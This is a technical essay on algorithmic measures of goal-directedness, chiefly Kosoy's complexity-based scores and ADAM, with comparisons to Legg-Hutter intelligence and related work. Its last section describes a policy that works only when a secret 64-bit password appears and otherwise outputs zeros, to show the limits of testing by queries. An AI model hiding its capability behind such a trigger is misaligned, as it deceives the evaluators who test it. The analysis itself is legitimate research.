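These figures count every policy equally. Kosoy instead gives each policy a weight of 2 to the power −C, so policies with a lower C count for more. Suppose that, among the policies that do at least as well as π, the one with the lowest C has a C of 17,700 bits and accounts for nearly all the weight. Then the optimisation power of π is also about 17,700 bits, and subtracting the complexity of the goal and the prior gives g.

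The two quantities could differ greatly if a great many policies with high C together outweighed the one with the lowest C. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) gives an example with strings in place of policies and K in place of C. Each n-bit string whose complexity is close to n has a weight of only about 2⁻ⁿ, but a random n-bit string is quite likely to be one of them, so their combined weight is far higher. Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, prove that a large gap can occur only in sets they call exotic, which contain a lot of information about which programs halt and which no process can be expected to generate. This result makes Kosoy's "essentially" plausible for the version of her definition that uses K, but doesn't prove it for C, where the weights also depend on computing time.

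Commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that optimisation power does not count the effort of the search. One compared an agent that climbs a single hill with an agent that finds the highest peak among many. If both reach equally rare heights, they get the same number of bits, though the second task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was only adding up a measure over outcomes, and that a problem that one kind of search cannot solve may be easy for another. Since a program already existed that played provably correct moves in draughts (checkers) from the opening position, another commenter concluded that, on this account, playing the game no longer required any optimisation power.

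Kosoy's weights address part of this complaint. A policy that takes a long search to produce has a higher C and so a lower weight, even if somebody has already done the search, because C counts the work from scratch. But the logarithm keeps the effect small at ordinary penalties per doubling, since searching a thousand times longer adds only about ten doublings.

### The effect of prices

Kosoy makes two claims about higher penalties on computation, without proving either. One is that raising the penalties can lower a policy's score by at most a constant. Informally, an agent that is very intelligent when computation is lightly penalized remains so when it is heavily penalized. In the factoring example, raising the penalty for a doubling from 100 to 200 bits increases the figure for the utility from 5,500 to 9,000 and the figure for the block method from 17,700 to 30,400, so the limit on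 the score rises from 12,200 to 21,400.

A weak version of this claim holds because increasing the penalty for computation never lowers a competing policy's total penalty. For a given goal and prior, the score can therefore fall by at most the combined increase in C(U) and the prior's penalty. C(U) rises by 3,500 bits for the factoring goal, but the amount depends on how much computation the goal requires. If a goal takes longer to evaluate than to pursue, its penalty grows faster than those of the policies that achieve it. Kosoy doesn't say what her constant may depend on, and it isn't clear that one constant would work for all policies.

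She also thinks that a policy that is perfectly goal-directed at low prices is perfectly goal-directed at higher ones. This seems right. Prices don't affect whether any finite automaton can match a policy. They matter only because the charge for the prior must stay finite, and ζ0 changes with prices. But raising prices can multiply the weight of any environment in ζ0 by at most a fixed factor, so a finite charge stays finite.

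A very small penalty per doubling causes a different problem, because it can favor a lookup table far too large for anyone to store. For the factoring box, the table would need an entry for each of about 2¹²³ pairs of numbers. At 1 bit per doubling, the gates and steps for this table add only about 110 bits more than those for trial division. The program that writes the table may well be more than 110 bits shorter, because it can do the multiplications itself and doesn't have to lay out any dividers. The table would then have the lowest total of any way to factor. At 100 bits per doubling, the table's penalty is about 11,000 bits larger than trial division's, and no plausible reduction in program length makes up for that.

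When only one resource is penalized, Kosoy suggests also measuring intelligence by the lowest penalty per unit at which a policy becomes perfectly goal-directed. She notes that ζ0 has the form of a Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which in physics gives states of higher energy exponentially less probability. The penalties correspond to quantities such as temperature, and she speculates that the lowest penalty may mark something like a phase transition. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (Baez and Stay, 2010) had already studied collections of programs in this way. One of its thermodynamic quantities measures how much the average program length has to fall for the average logarithm of running time to rise by a given amount.

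The case for counting computation came up again after Kosoy published ADAM, which counts only description length, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). A commenter on the article argued that explicit optimisation algorithms are short, so some very agentic programs might get a low score. In the article, Kosoy says that ADAM will eventually need "frugal" priors and a matching measure of complexity. She doesn't think limiting the resources of the programs in the prior is enough to make an agent practical. Such priors, including the speed prior, typically lead to agents that a computer could simulate in principle but not in any reasonable time.

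## The definition without limits on computation

Kosoy's correction to her own comment lets K take the place of C, because the search program that ruined the definition based on plain description length can't contain a program for the uncomputable Solomonoff prior. A policy π has an unbounded score of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

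K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0||ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ0 is the full Solomonoff prior, with no penalty for slow environments.

One can picture this prior as a universal machine that runs a program made of coin tosses and acts as the environment. The probability that the lamp lights after the first press is then the chance that such a program outputs "lit". Running more programs for longer gives better lower bounds on the probabilities, say 0.41 for lit and 0.38 for dark. The other 0.21 is the probability of programs that have not produced an output yet. Some of them will later and some never will, and no general method can tell which. Because some never will, the two probabilities can add up to less than 1, which is why Kosoy calls the result a semi-environment.

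A betting game shows how this can make the best policy impossible for any program to compute. All programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A box shows the agent a number n, and the agent bets on whether the box will answer "lit" or "dark". There are two kinds of box. After the bet, the first kind runs program n and answers "lit" only once the program stops, while the second answers "dark" immediately. The agent thinks the box is twice as likely to be the first kind as the second.

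If program n stops, "lit" is the better bet by two to one. If it never stops, a box of the first make never responds and pays nothing on either bet, so "dark" is better. The best policy therefore bets "lit" exactly when program n stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every n. A Solomonoff prior must also give weight to every other environment, but one can choose the weights so that the others never change which bet is better.

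A program can still search using the estimates it has after some number of steps, T. It has to contain U, the machine, the search instructions and T. If the first three take 2,800 bits, as in the earlier example, the program takes 2,800 + K(T) bits. In the betting game, it runs program n for T steps and bets "dark" if n is still running. No T is large enough for every n, so the collapse proof puts no limit on the complexity of the best policy.

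### ADAM

Kosoy gave the idea a new form in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. ADAM considers every computable utility function U and every universal machine M, and takes the beliefs to be ζ_M, the Solomonoff prior of M. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write the measure as

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility, for U under ζ_M, is at least that of π. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the utility function and the machine, so anything they share counts once.

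The choice of the machine M determines the agent's initial beliefs. For example, a machine could check whether its program begins with ten 1s. If it does, the machine runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine, and if not, it runs the lever box. This machine is universal, since it can run any program with ten extra bits in front. Its Solomonoff prior gives the lever box at least 1,023/1,024 of the weight and divides the rest among all computable environments. An agent with this prior is nearly certain that it faces the lever box but could still learn that it was wrong.

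In the 2020 version, the penalty for a prior like this is at most 10 bits, whichever environment receives the other 1,023/1,024 of the probability. ADAM also counts the bits needed to describe the favoured environment, because a description of M has to include that environment. This seems a clear improvement, since the Kullback–Leibler term was supposed to measure the complexity of the beliefs and didn't.

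A utility function is computable here if some program can take any history and any margin of error and always stop with the utility to within that margin. The program can read only finitely many steps of the history before it stops, so events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to the utility. One commenter proposed a counterexample in which the utility depends on whether a certain symbol ever appears. Kosoy answered that this function isn't computable, because no finite stretch of history without the symbol shows that it will never appear. Discounted sums of computable rewards are computable.

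*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, an agent's "telos", which is the complexity of its behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to the behaviour. ADAM replaces the agent's own policy with the simplest policy that does at least as well. Telos doesn't include this step, so it depends heavily on what "corresponds" means. If it only means that the behaviour maximises the utility, a policy chosen by coin tosses has a huge telos, because it maximises a constant utility.

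### What short proofs establish

As in the version with C, a computable policy can't score more than its own description length. Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. No policy scores far below zero, because under a constant utility every policy does equally well, and the formula then gives the length of the simplest policy minus the length of one fixed utility and machine. This number is small and is the same for every π.

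Changing the reference machine on which K measures program length alters ADAM by at most a constant. If every K(π′) and every K(U, M) shifts by at most a million bits, the difference shifts by at most two million bits for every U and M, and so does the largest difference. An infinite score stays infinite, so the choice of reference machine doesn't affect which policies count as perfectly goal-directed.

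Computable policies can reach any score, however high. For example, suppose the betting game's utility and machine together need 3,000 bits, and the target score is a million.

1. Fewer than 2 to the power of 1,003,000 policies have a description shorter than 1,003,000 bits.
2. No computable policy is optimal in this game, so each of these falls short of the optimum by some positive amount. There are finitely many of them, so one of the shortfalls is the smallest. Call it δ.
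3. Write down what the best policy does until everything that can still happen is worth less than δ, and press left from then on. The result is a finite table, so a program can contain it.
4. This table loses less than δ. Any policy that does at least as well must therefore have a description of at least 1,003,000 bits, and subtracting 3,000 leaves a score of at least a million.

The proof does not show how to find the table, and no program much shorter than the table's score can output it. No program can compute ADAM either, for the same reason that none can compute K. If a program could compute ADAM, adding a few instructions would let it print the first finite table that scores over a million. The extended program would still be far shorter than a million bits, which is too short to output that table.

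The same trick works with proofs in place of computations. A short program can search through the proofs from a given set of axioms until it finds one showing that a particular table scores over a million, and then print that table. If the axioms are sound, it will never find such a proof, so for each set of axioms there is a limit above which nobody can prove a score for any particular computable policy. Infinitely many policies score above that limit, which makes the definition awkward to use for detecting agents.

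Xu and Rivera use a cruder measure because ADAM requires a maximum over all utility functions and universal machines. They work with small environments in which the state and action determine the next state. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ policies, about a million. They draw reward functions at random and divide how often a given policy comes out as optimal by how often it would be drawn uniformly at random from all policies. A policy that comes out as optimal one time in a thousand gets a ratio of about 1,049. They use sparse utility functions, which reward only a few transitions, instead of simple ones. A classifier trained on policies from both kinds of draw can estimate the ratio without counting.

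### Universal intelligence and the choice of machine

ADAM is partly a response to an older measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of a policy as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum is over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V is the policy's expected total reward in μ. Simpler environments get more weight. AIXI has the highest Υ by definition, since it maximises this kind of weighted average.

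Legg and Hutter check the formula against a few agents. A random policy does badly in almost every environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one complicated environment, which has little weight, and fails to exploit trivial regularities in others. It therefore ranks below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Under ADAM, Deep Blue also gets little credit for its chess, but this is because an exhaustive search of all possible games plays at least as well and needs only a few thousand bits beyond the rules and the opponent. The interpretation "wants to win at chess" therefore can't yield a score above a few thousand.

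The choice of reference machine also affects the two measures differently. Switching machines changes each K(μ) by at most a constant, so it changes each weight in Υ by at most a constant factor. This is a very weak bound for a quantity between 0 and 1. Suppose one environment rewards only pressing left and another only pressing right, with complexities of 10 and 12 bits. Considering just these two, "always press left" has four times the Υ of "always press right". On a machine where the complexities are 12 and 10, the ranking is reversed. K and ADAM have no upper limit, so a constant difference becomes negligible when they are large enough. Kosoy notes that the only comparable case for Υ is when it approaches 0, which is no help.

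Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They suggest limiting the machine's complexity, for example by counting its states and symbols, but they had found no elegant way to single out one machine. Leike and Hutter use dogmatic priors to show that a bad choice of machine can have a large effect. On a machine whose prior is dogmatic about "always press left", a policy that starts by pressing right can have a Υ below 0.01, however well it would learn in ordinary environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

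AIXI is also the best policy for such a machine, which complicates Kosoy's claim, repeated by Xu and Rivera, that ADAM gives AIXI an infinite score. The claim holds only for a utility and a machine under which no computable policy is optimal, as in the betting game. Every π′ in the minimum then has infinite K, and subtracting the finite K(U, M) leaves infinity. But Kosoy had pointed out in 2020 that on some universal machines AIXI is computable, and may even repeat a single action forever because it expects a bad outcome from any other. "Always press left" has a description of perhaps 100 bits, so if AIXI is that policy, it scores at most 100. Constant utilities are also a problem, because every policy is then optimal and any of them could be called AIXI.

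ADAM considers all machines, so there is no need to choose one for the agent's beliefs. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, it also doesn't require the reward to arrive through a special channel. But its score has no connection with success in the actual world. Suppose a machine's prior makes an agent sure that pressing right in the first century is fatal, and the machine then presents it with the betting game. The best policy for this machine presses left for a hundred years whatever the lamp does. Its score is still infinite, because no program can match its later bets. The wasted century would lower its Υ, at least on an ordinary machine. Whether a measure should reflect actual success depends on what one wants to measure, since an agent with absurd beliefs can still pursue a goal.

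### Short programs with enormous running times

The main objection to ADAM, raised by the commenter, is that optimisation algorithms can be short. A program that approximates AIXI has to contain a goal, general instructions and a limit on computing time, and none of these needs to be long. Hutter described a version of AIXI with limits on the time and length of the programs it considers.

An enormous time limit can have a short description. The Ackermann function A, a standard example of a very fast-growing function, takes a few lines of code, and A(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. Writing down k takes about log₂ k bits, so the limit A(k, k) adds very little to a program's length but allows more computing time than any physical machine could ever have.

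Now suppose the general instructions take 5,000 bits and the goal, U*, takes 100,000. The approximation then has a description of about 105,000 bits. One might hope that it gets a score near that, but consider how ADAM would interpret it:

- If the interpretation (U, M) is at least as complex as U*, it costs at least 100,000 bits. The approximation's own length is 105,000, so the score under this interpretation is at most about 5,000.
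- If the interpretation is simpler, put its U and M into the same 5,000 bits of instructions, with the same time limit. The resulting policy aims directly at U, so it should do at least as well by U as a policy that aims at U*. Its length exceeds K(U, M) by about 5,000 bits, and the score is again at most about 5,000.

So the approximation's score is about equal to the length of its general instructions, no matter how complicated its goal is or how well it pursues it. The second case assumes that a policy aiming at U does better by the standard of U than one aiming at U*. The commenter didn't claim that this always holds. Exceptions could come from short programs that stop only after more steps than the limit allows, and the commenter thought it would be a strange vindication of ADAM if it worked only because of these.

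In the betting game, one policy runs program n for A(4, 4) steps and bets "dark" if it hasn't stopped. This policy takes a few hundred bits to describe, so it scores at most a few hundred. Another policy bets correctly on a huge number of programs. To do this for the first billion, it only needs the number of them that stop, which takes 30 bits. It runs them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. With a million bits, it can do this for the first 2^1,000,000 programs, and it probably scores somewhere near a million. Among these programs, the two policies make the same bet on every one that never stops and every one that stops soon enough for anybody to see it. The second policy scores higher only because it also predicts the programs that stop after more than A(4, 4) steps.

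Kosoy replied that she already knew this, and that it was why she expected the unbounded version to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a complexity measure that counts computation, such as C, or preferably one based on a "frugal" universal prior. This handles the example. If a program really takes A(4, 4) steps to produce its circuit, the logarithm of its running time is about 2^(2^65536), so with any ordinary penalty per doubling of running time, the program no longer scores as simpler than the alternatives.

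I think the reply concedes a lot, though. The unbounded version is attractive because its basic properties can be proved in a few lines, without assuming that factoring or any other problem is hard. Those proofs work because no program can find the best policy, however long it runs, which is never the case for an agent that people could build or meet.

### Open questions about the scores

In 2023 Kosoy knew little about ADAM beyond these basic properties, and the questions she listed then about its values still seem to be open. One is whether ADAM's definition and two variants all agree up to a constant. The first variant replaces the simplest policy that does at least as well as π with all such policies, and takes minus the logarithm of their combined weight under a Solomonoff prior over policies. Its value is never more than a constant above ADAM's, and it could be well below because many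 complicated policies together can outweigh the simplest one. The second variant also uses a Solomonoff prior over utility functions and machines. Kosoy slightly prefers the version with the simplest policy, because she couldn't fully establish for the others what she knows about the scores that computable policies reach.

Random policies are a harder test. No short program can output a policy with a high score, but coin tosses easily produce policies with a high K, and a good measure shouldn't classify these as agents. Xu and Rivera state that random policies score near zero. Kosoy only conjectures a similar result. In 2020 she conjectured, for the score that counts computation, that the average score of a randomly generated policy is at most proportional to the complexity of the process that generates it.

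There is a fairly good argument for the conjecture. Suppose a utility and a machine together take k bits to describe. The chance that a random policy ranks in the top 2^−(k+20) of what the same process produces is at most 2^−(k+20). Over all utilities and machines, these chances add up to at most 2^−20, because the sum of 2^−k is at most 1. So at most about one in a million random policies stand out by more than k + 20 bits on any goal, even if the goal is chosen afterwards to suit the policy.

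At least a 2^−(k+20) share of all policies do as well as such a policy or better. By Epstein and Levin's theorem, a set that large normally has a member that can be described in about k + 20 bits, plus the length of the description of the random process. Subtracting k leaves a low score. But the theorem has an exception for sets that contain a lot of information about which programs halt, and a set defined by performance under a Solomonoff prior may well be one.

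Kosoy also asks how much agency a policy with few internal states can have. A policy with n internal states and two possible observations needs a table with 2n entries for the next state, each of about log₂ n bits, and n entries for the action. With 1,024 states and two actions, the table takes 21,504 bits. Its size grows on the order of n log n bits, so the score can't grow faster than that, but nobody knows whether any n-state policy comes close to this limit.

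A commenter thought the limit would be far lower if ADAM allowed only utilities that a program can compare exactly. A short program, containing only the number n besides its search procedure, could then try every machine with up to n states and imitate the best. Kosoy answered that the program still couldn't tell which machine is best, since measuring performance involves the Solomonoff prior. It could approximate the answer if it contained enough information about which programs halt, but that would make it longer. She also objected that requiring exact comparison would restrict utilities to finitely many steps and rule out even ordinary discounting. The best policy would then always have a finite description, which would cap the score for each utility.

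Her "hierarchy" question is about gaps between scores. She wants a function f, growing as slowly as possible, such that for every n some policy scores between n and n + f(n). Each computable policy has a finite score, and these scores have no upper limit, so there are infinitely many different scores. But the proof that they have no upper limit shows only that some table scores at least, say, a million, and that table might score much more.

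Kosoy expects the measure to change again in infra-Bayesian physicalism, her framework in which hypotheses are about which computations the universe runs rather than what one agent will observe. It seems to her that one can't define an ideal agent there, so there would be no counterpart of AIXI at the top of the scale. A measure of agency would still make sense, and she hopes to use one to identify which of the universe's computations are agents.

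## Whether a policy can be hidden in the utility, the prior or a test

A score for goal-directedness would be worthless if an observer could raise it by writing a policy's own actions into the goal or the prior. Kosoy says her 2020 definition rules this out, because a goal or prior that contains the policy leaves no difference in complexity for the score to measure. This is true of the goal but, under her own explanation of the penalty, not of the prior, so a list of coin tosses can score in the thousands. Kosoy gives no worked examples, so the calculations here are not hers, and the program lengths in them are guesses.

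### Hiding the policy in the utility

A commenter put the objection about goals to Kosoy in terms of wrappers, which are short pieces of code that run another program and add little of their own. The contrived utility, which the commenter took from Leike and colleagues, is a wrapper around the policy it rewards. So any policy that never randomises maximises a reward function that is hardly more complex than the policy, whether or not the measure of complexity includes computation. The commenter asked whether Kosoy had a way to avoid this, or whether she meant to use the small overhead to tell goal-directed policies from the rest.

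Kosoy replied that C(U) is about equal to C(π) in this construction, so the score is about zero. The commenter had called the overhead minimal, but Kosoy considered it very large, because a goal only helps if it is much simpler than the policy, which requires a substantially negative overhead. The commenter still didn't see how that could happen. They argued that any trick that compresses the reward function also compresses the policy, because one can read the policy back out of the rewards. Kosoy answered that this is true only of the contrived reward function.

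An example shows that they were both right. Take a policy for the lever box with a C of 10,000 bits, where each doubling of gates or steps adds 100 bits, as in the factoring example. The wrapper adds perhaps 200 bits of program and a few gates, so C(U) is at most about 10,200. Suppose somebody finds a program with a C of 7,000 bits that computes the same rewards. Then there is also a policy with a C of about 7,400 bits that gets as much reward. At each step it feeds both levers to the reward circuit and presses the one that gives the reward. The second copy of the circuit doubles both the gates and the steps, which adds 200 bits, and the instructions add another 200. So this interpretation gives a score of at most 400, however well the reward function compresses.

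The same argument applies to policies that randomise. If every press the policy might make is rewarded, an agent can always press the first rewarded lever without losing any reward.

But the score is the highest that any utility and prior can give, so one useless interpretation does not lower it. For the factoring policy, the utility that checks an answer by multiplying has a C of 5,500 bits and allows a score of up to 12,200. Every policy maximises something, as the commenter said, but Kosoy's score measures how many bits the best such goal saves, and the wrapper saves none.

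The commenter's argument weakens when there are many actions to try. In the factoring box, an answer is one of 2¹²⁸ pairs of numbers, and a circuit that tries them all needs 128 more doublings of gates and 128 more of steps, or 25,600 bits. A utility that looks contrived can therefore still give a large score. For example, if the factoring policy names the smaller prime first, the reward "1 if the answer is the one that the factoring policy would give" is the same function as "1 if the two numbers multiply to the number shown, smaller first". C measures the complexity of the function, not of a particular program for it, so this utility has a complexity of about 5,500 bits rather than 17,700. Kosoy's approximation, C(U) ≈ C(π), is therefore wrong for this wrapper. The wrapper is harmless, though, because a program can compute the reward without working out what the policy would do. If the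 agent had to enter its answer one bit at a time, and the reward for each bit depended on whether it was correct, a program for the reward would have to factor the number too, and the approximation would hold again.

Leike and colleagues noted in 2018 that the size of such a reward function matters. Their proof requires only that the function exists, but they added that practical use depends on whether a learned model of the user's wishes has enough capacity to represent the function and can learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

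The commenter also mentioned *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), an earlier attempt to compare goals with direct descriptions. In that paper, a "device" is a system described by its rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an "agent" is a system described by the function it optimises. The method gives each kind of description half of the prior probability, divides that half among the descriptions of that kind, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a system is an agent, given what it did.

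Orseau and colleagues ran into the same two difficulties as Kosoy. A Solomonoff-type prior over devices includes an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter. The speed prior instead penalises devices for their computing time but doesn't penalise agents for optimisation, and then everything may look like an agent. Their suggested remedy is to count the length of a goal twice. Roughly, a device with a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps then counts as ℓ + log₂(t) bits, and a wrapper that presents it as an agent counts as 2ℓ. The wrapper is favoured only if log₂(t) is larger than ℓ. A 100-bit program that ran for 2²⁰⁰ steps would still be classified as an agent, because the wrapper counts as 200 bits and the device as 300. Kosoy doesn't need the factor of two, because C(U) already includes the time that the utility takes to compute.

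In the experiments, the only possible goals were to reach one of four coloured balloons in a small grid, so a policy could not be hidden in the utility. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, with odds of hundreds of millions to one. A triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent, with odds of about 900 to one. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also clearly classified as a device, although someone might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

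### Hiding the policy in the prior

Suppose we toss a coin 10,000 times and record the results as a list of lefts and rights. One policy presses the levers in that order, whatever the lamp does, and then presses left forever. Hardly anyone would call this policy goal-directed.

Let the utility be the ordinary one, a reward whenever the lamp is lit, with γ = 0.999 and rewards scaled so that a lamp that is always lit gives a total of 1. The punishing environment is a box whose lamp stays lit as long as the agent follows the list and goes dark forever at the first mistake. After the list ends, either lever keeps the lamp lit. The prior ζ gives this box a weight of 1,024/1,025 and ζ0 the remaining 1/1,025.

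The penalty for this prior, D_KL(ζ0||ζ), compares the weights of the components that make up ζ0 and ζ. Both can be split into two components, ζ0 itself and the punishing box. The first has a weight of 1 in ζ0 and 1/1,025 in ζ, so the divergence is at most log₂(1,025), or about 10 bits. The punishing box adds nothing, because it has no weight in ζ0 in this split and the divergence averages only over components that do. The length of the list therefore doesn't affect the penalty.

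A rival policy that leaves the list after k correct presses gets k steps of light from the punishing box and then darkness. As Leike and Hutter note, two policies that agree for k steps can differ in value by at most γᵏ, and here the rival loses exactly that much in the punishing box. It can make up the loss only in the ζ0 part of the prior, where there is at most 1/1,025 to gain. It therefore does at least as well as the coin-toss policy only if

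(1,024/1,025) × 0.999ᵏ ≤ 1/1,025,

which means that 0.999ᵏ can be at most 1/1,024. The smallest k that satisfies this is 6,929.

So every policy that does at least as well must reproduce the first 6,929 tosses. Fewer than one in 1,024 sequences of that length have a description shorter than 6,919 bits. If computation carries little or no penalty, and we allow 500 bits for the utility, 10 for the prior and 300 for instructions for reading the presses off a rival policy, the coin-toss policy scores at least 6,100. A rival could randomise instead of following the list exactly, but this would save only about a dozen bits.

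The score can grow without limit. With γ = 0.999999, a rival has to copy about 6.9 million presses, which a longer list of tosses can supply. The penalty for the prior is still 10 bits, and the new discount factor takes only a few more bits to write down. Almost any infinite sequence of coin tosses therefore passes every threshold.

This contradicts Kosoy's conjecture that the policies from a simple random process have a low average score. It also contradicts a result she thought she could prove, that high scores are rare among the policies a given random process produces. Tossing a coin at every step is about as simple as a random process can be, yet nearly all the policies it produces have unlimited scores. The argument for the conjecture in the case of ADAM relied on the assumption that an interpretation with a penalty of k bits takes k bits to describe. That assumption fails for the punishing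 box, which has a penalty of 10 bits but takes more than 10,000 bits to describe.

Kosoy also meant the divergence to exclude dogmatic priors. It guarantees that ζ gives some weight to everything ζ0 allows, but Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does this too. With ε = 0.01 and ζ0 as the original prior in their construction, that prior's penalty is less than 8 bits.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a bad universal prior, and mentions adding exploration to AIXI as a remedy. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration helps when building an agent that learns, but it doesn't help with Kosoy's definition, in which the prior is part of an observer's interpretation and the best-fitting interpretation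 determines the score.

### Repairing the penalty for beliefs

An obvious repair is to reverse the arguments. D_KL(ζ||ζ0) measures how badly ζ0 predicts what ζ generates, and ζ mostly generates the behaviour of the punishing box. A program for this box must contain the list of 10,000 tosses, so its weight in ζ0 is less than about 2^(−10,000). If one compares weights program by program, the reversed penalty is close to 10,000 bits, and hiding the coin-toss policy in the prior gives it no advantage.

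However, this repair requires giving up part of Kosoy's definition. She takes the lowest divergence over all ways of splitting the two priors into components, and ζ0 also contains the punishing box in a less obvious way, with a far higher weight.

With the list shortened to two presses, left and left, we can compare the punishing box with a timer box, which ignores the levers. The timer box's lamp is equally likely to stay lit for both steps, go dark at the second step, or be dark from the start.

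| Presses | Timer box | Punishing box | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1/3 for each pattern | lit, lit | lit, dark or dark, dark, with 1/2 each |
| left, right | 1/3 for each pattern | lit, dark | lit, lit or dark, dark, with 1/2 each |
| right, either | 1/3 for each pattern | dark, dark | lit, lit or lit, dark, with 1/2 each |

The timer box behaves exactly like a mixture of the punishing box, with weight 1/3, and the remainder, with weight 2/3. The remainder is a legitimate environment because its first lamp depends only on the first press. The lamp lights with probability 1/2 after a left press and always lights after a right press, whichever lever comes next.

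The same subtraction works for the full list. A timer box with 10,001 equally likely patterns gives the punishing box a weight of 1/10,001, whatever is on the list. The timer box needs no list, so its C might be 500 bits, which would give it a weight of at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ in ζ0. The punishing box would then have a weight of at least 2⁻⁵¹⁴, so the reversed penalty would be at most 514 bits. The coin-toss policy would still score about 5,600.

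This happens because a divergence measures surprise during a single course of play. In that time, an agent can learn only one thing from the punishing box, which is when it made its first mistake. That is a number between 1 and 10,000 and takes about 13 bits. The rest of the list only affects what the lamp would have done if the agent had pressed something else. To count the whole list, the penalty has to depend on the description of the environment rather than on how surprising its output is.

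ADAM does this by subtracting K(U, M). Suppose the Solomonoff prior of the machine M gives the punishing box a weight of 1,023/1,024. Then a short program that contains M can recover the list:

1. For each of the first 10,000 steps, try both levers and run M on more and more programs to estimate how likely the lamp is to have stayed lit throughout.
2. As soon as the estimate for one lever passes 1/2, press that lever. The estimate for the other lever never gets above 1/1,024.
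3. After 10,000 steps, press left forever.

This program produces the coin-toss policy exactly, using M and perhaps a few hundred bits of instructions. So K(π) is at most a few hundred bits more than K(U, M), and the interpretation scores at most a few hundred, however M encodes the list. In the version that counts computation, one could use the C of the punishing box as the penalty. A rival would then recover each press by trying both levers in the box's circuit, as with the contrived utility.

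*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replaces the divergence with K(U, M) but does not discuss any fault in the older penalty. Its conclusion about contrived goals is the same as in 2020.

### Storing a test instead of the policy

The contrived utility is complex because it contains the whole policy. Perhaps it could contain much less and still identify the policy. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint, say of 256 bits. For a good hash function, the fastest known way to find a string with a given fingerprint is to try strings one by one.

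Suppose the utility stores the hash of the 10,000 coin tosses and equals 1 if the agent's first 10,000 presses have this hash and 0 otherwise. If a program for the hash function takes 3,000 bits, the utility takes about 3,300 bits, while the policy it is meant to identify takes 10,000. This seems to give a score of 6,700 without a punishing environment.

The argument overlooks that lists other than the original also pass. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists and 2²⁵⁶ hashes, so about 2⁹⁷⁴⁴ lists have the right hash. Some of these are simple. There are 2²⁶⁰ lists that consist of 260 freely chosen presses followed by 9,740 presses on the left. If the hash function behaves like a random one, each of them passes with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so on average 16 pass, and the probability that none does is about one in nine million. A policy that plays one of the passing lists takes 260 bits plus a line or two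 of code, which is less than the utility takes.

Finding this list would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. This difficulty doesn't affect the score, even when the score counts computation, because the definition considers every policy that does at least as well. One of those policies has a short program that already contains the right 260 presses and runs immediately.

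A longer hash is no better. If the hash has n bits, some list with a description of about n bits matches the target, and the utility has to store the target's n bits. The target can't be compressed, because the hash of a random list is itself random.

The calculation changes if the target is simple. Suppose the utility rewards any list of 20,000 presses whose 10,000-bit hash is all zeros. The program for this utility contains only the hash function and the number 10,000, so it still takes about 3,000 bits. To produce such a list, a policy must either store about 10,000 bits or search through about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists, which also adds 10,000 bits at 1 bit per doubling of the steps. If the hash function has no shortcut, the policy scores about 7,000. Under plain description length it would score zero, because the search steps would add no bits.

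This case doesn't let anyone hide an arbitrary policy, because a list chosen by coin tosses passes the test with probability 2^−10,000. A policy that does pass has solved a hard problem that can be stated briefly, and the definition with computation is meant to detect such policies.

### Padding the policy and rewriting its program

One could make the policy look complex instead of making the goal look simple. If the factoring box had a spare button with no effect, a policy could factor every product and also press the button in a pattern set by 10,000 coin tosses. This would raise the policy's C by about 10,000 bits.

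Its score doesn't change. The utility and the beliefs ignore the button, so a policy that factors and leaves the button alone does just as well, and the score depends on the cheapest such policy. An observer could choose a goal that requires the pattern as well as the factors. Then the cheapest policy costs 10,000 bits more, but so does the goal. (With the divergence as the penalty for beliefs this breaks down, since the agent could believe that a wrong press on the button turns the box off.)

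Strictly, the button must make no difference under ζ, but the prior in the factoring example gives a weight of 2⁻²⁰ to ζ0, which includes environments where the button matters. The padded policy's expected utility may therefore be slightly lower than the plain one's. A rival would then have slightly less utility to match, and could fail to factor about one product in a million. This seems unlikely to reduce the computation needed for factoring by much.

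Changing the program doesn't change the score as long as the moves stay the same after every possible history. A programmer could add a million useless instructions to the chess player, encrypt its source code and decrypt it at every move, or replace the training code with the finished network. The score depends only on what the policy does and on how well other policies perform under the same utility and prior.

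### The limits of testing by queries

A definition based on a policy's complete behaviour resists these tricks, but an observer never sees all of that behaviour. Suppose the factoring box first shows a 64-bit number and then the products to be factored. A policy could factor every product if the first number is one particular password, and answer every product with zeros otherwise.

This policy scores nearly as high as the ordinary factoring policy. One can interpret it as an agent that wants to name factors and believes the box will start with the password. The password adds 64 bits to the description of the beliefs, so the score falls by about 64 bits out of a possible 12,200. Rivals don't need to contain the password, because under these beliefs a policy that always factors does just as well.

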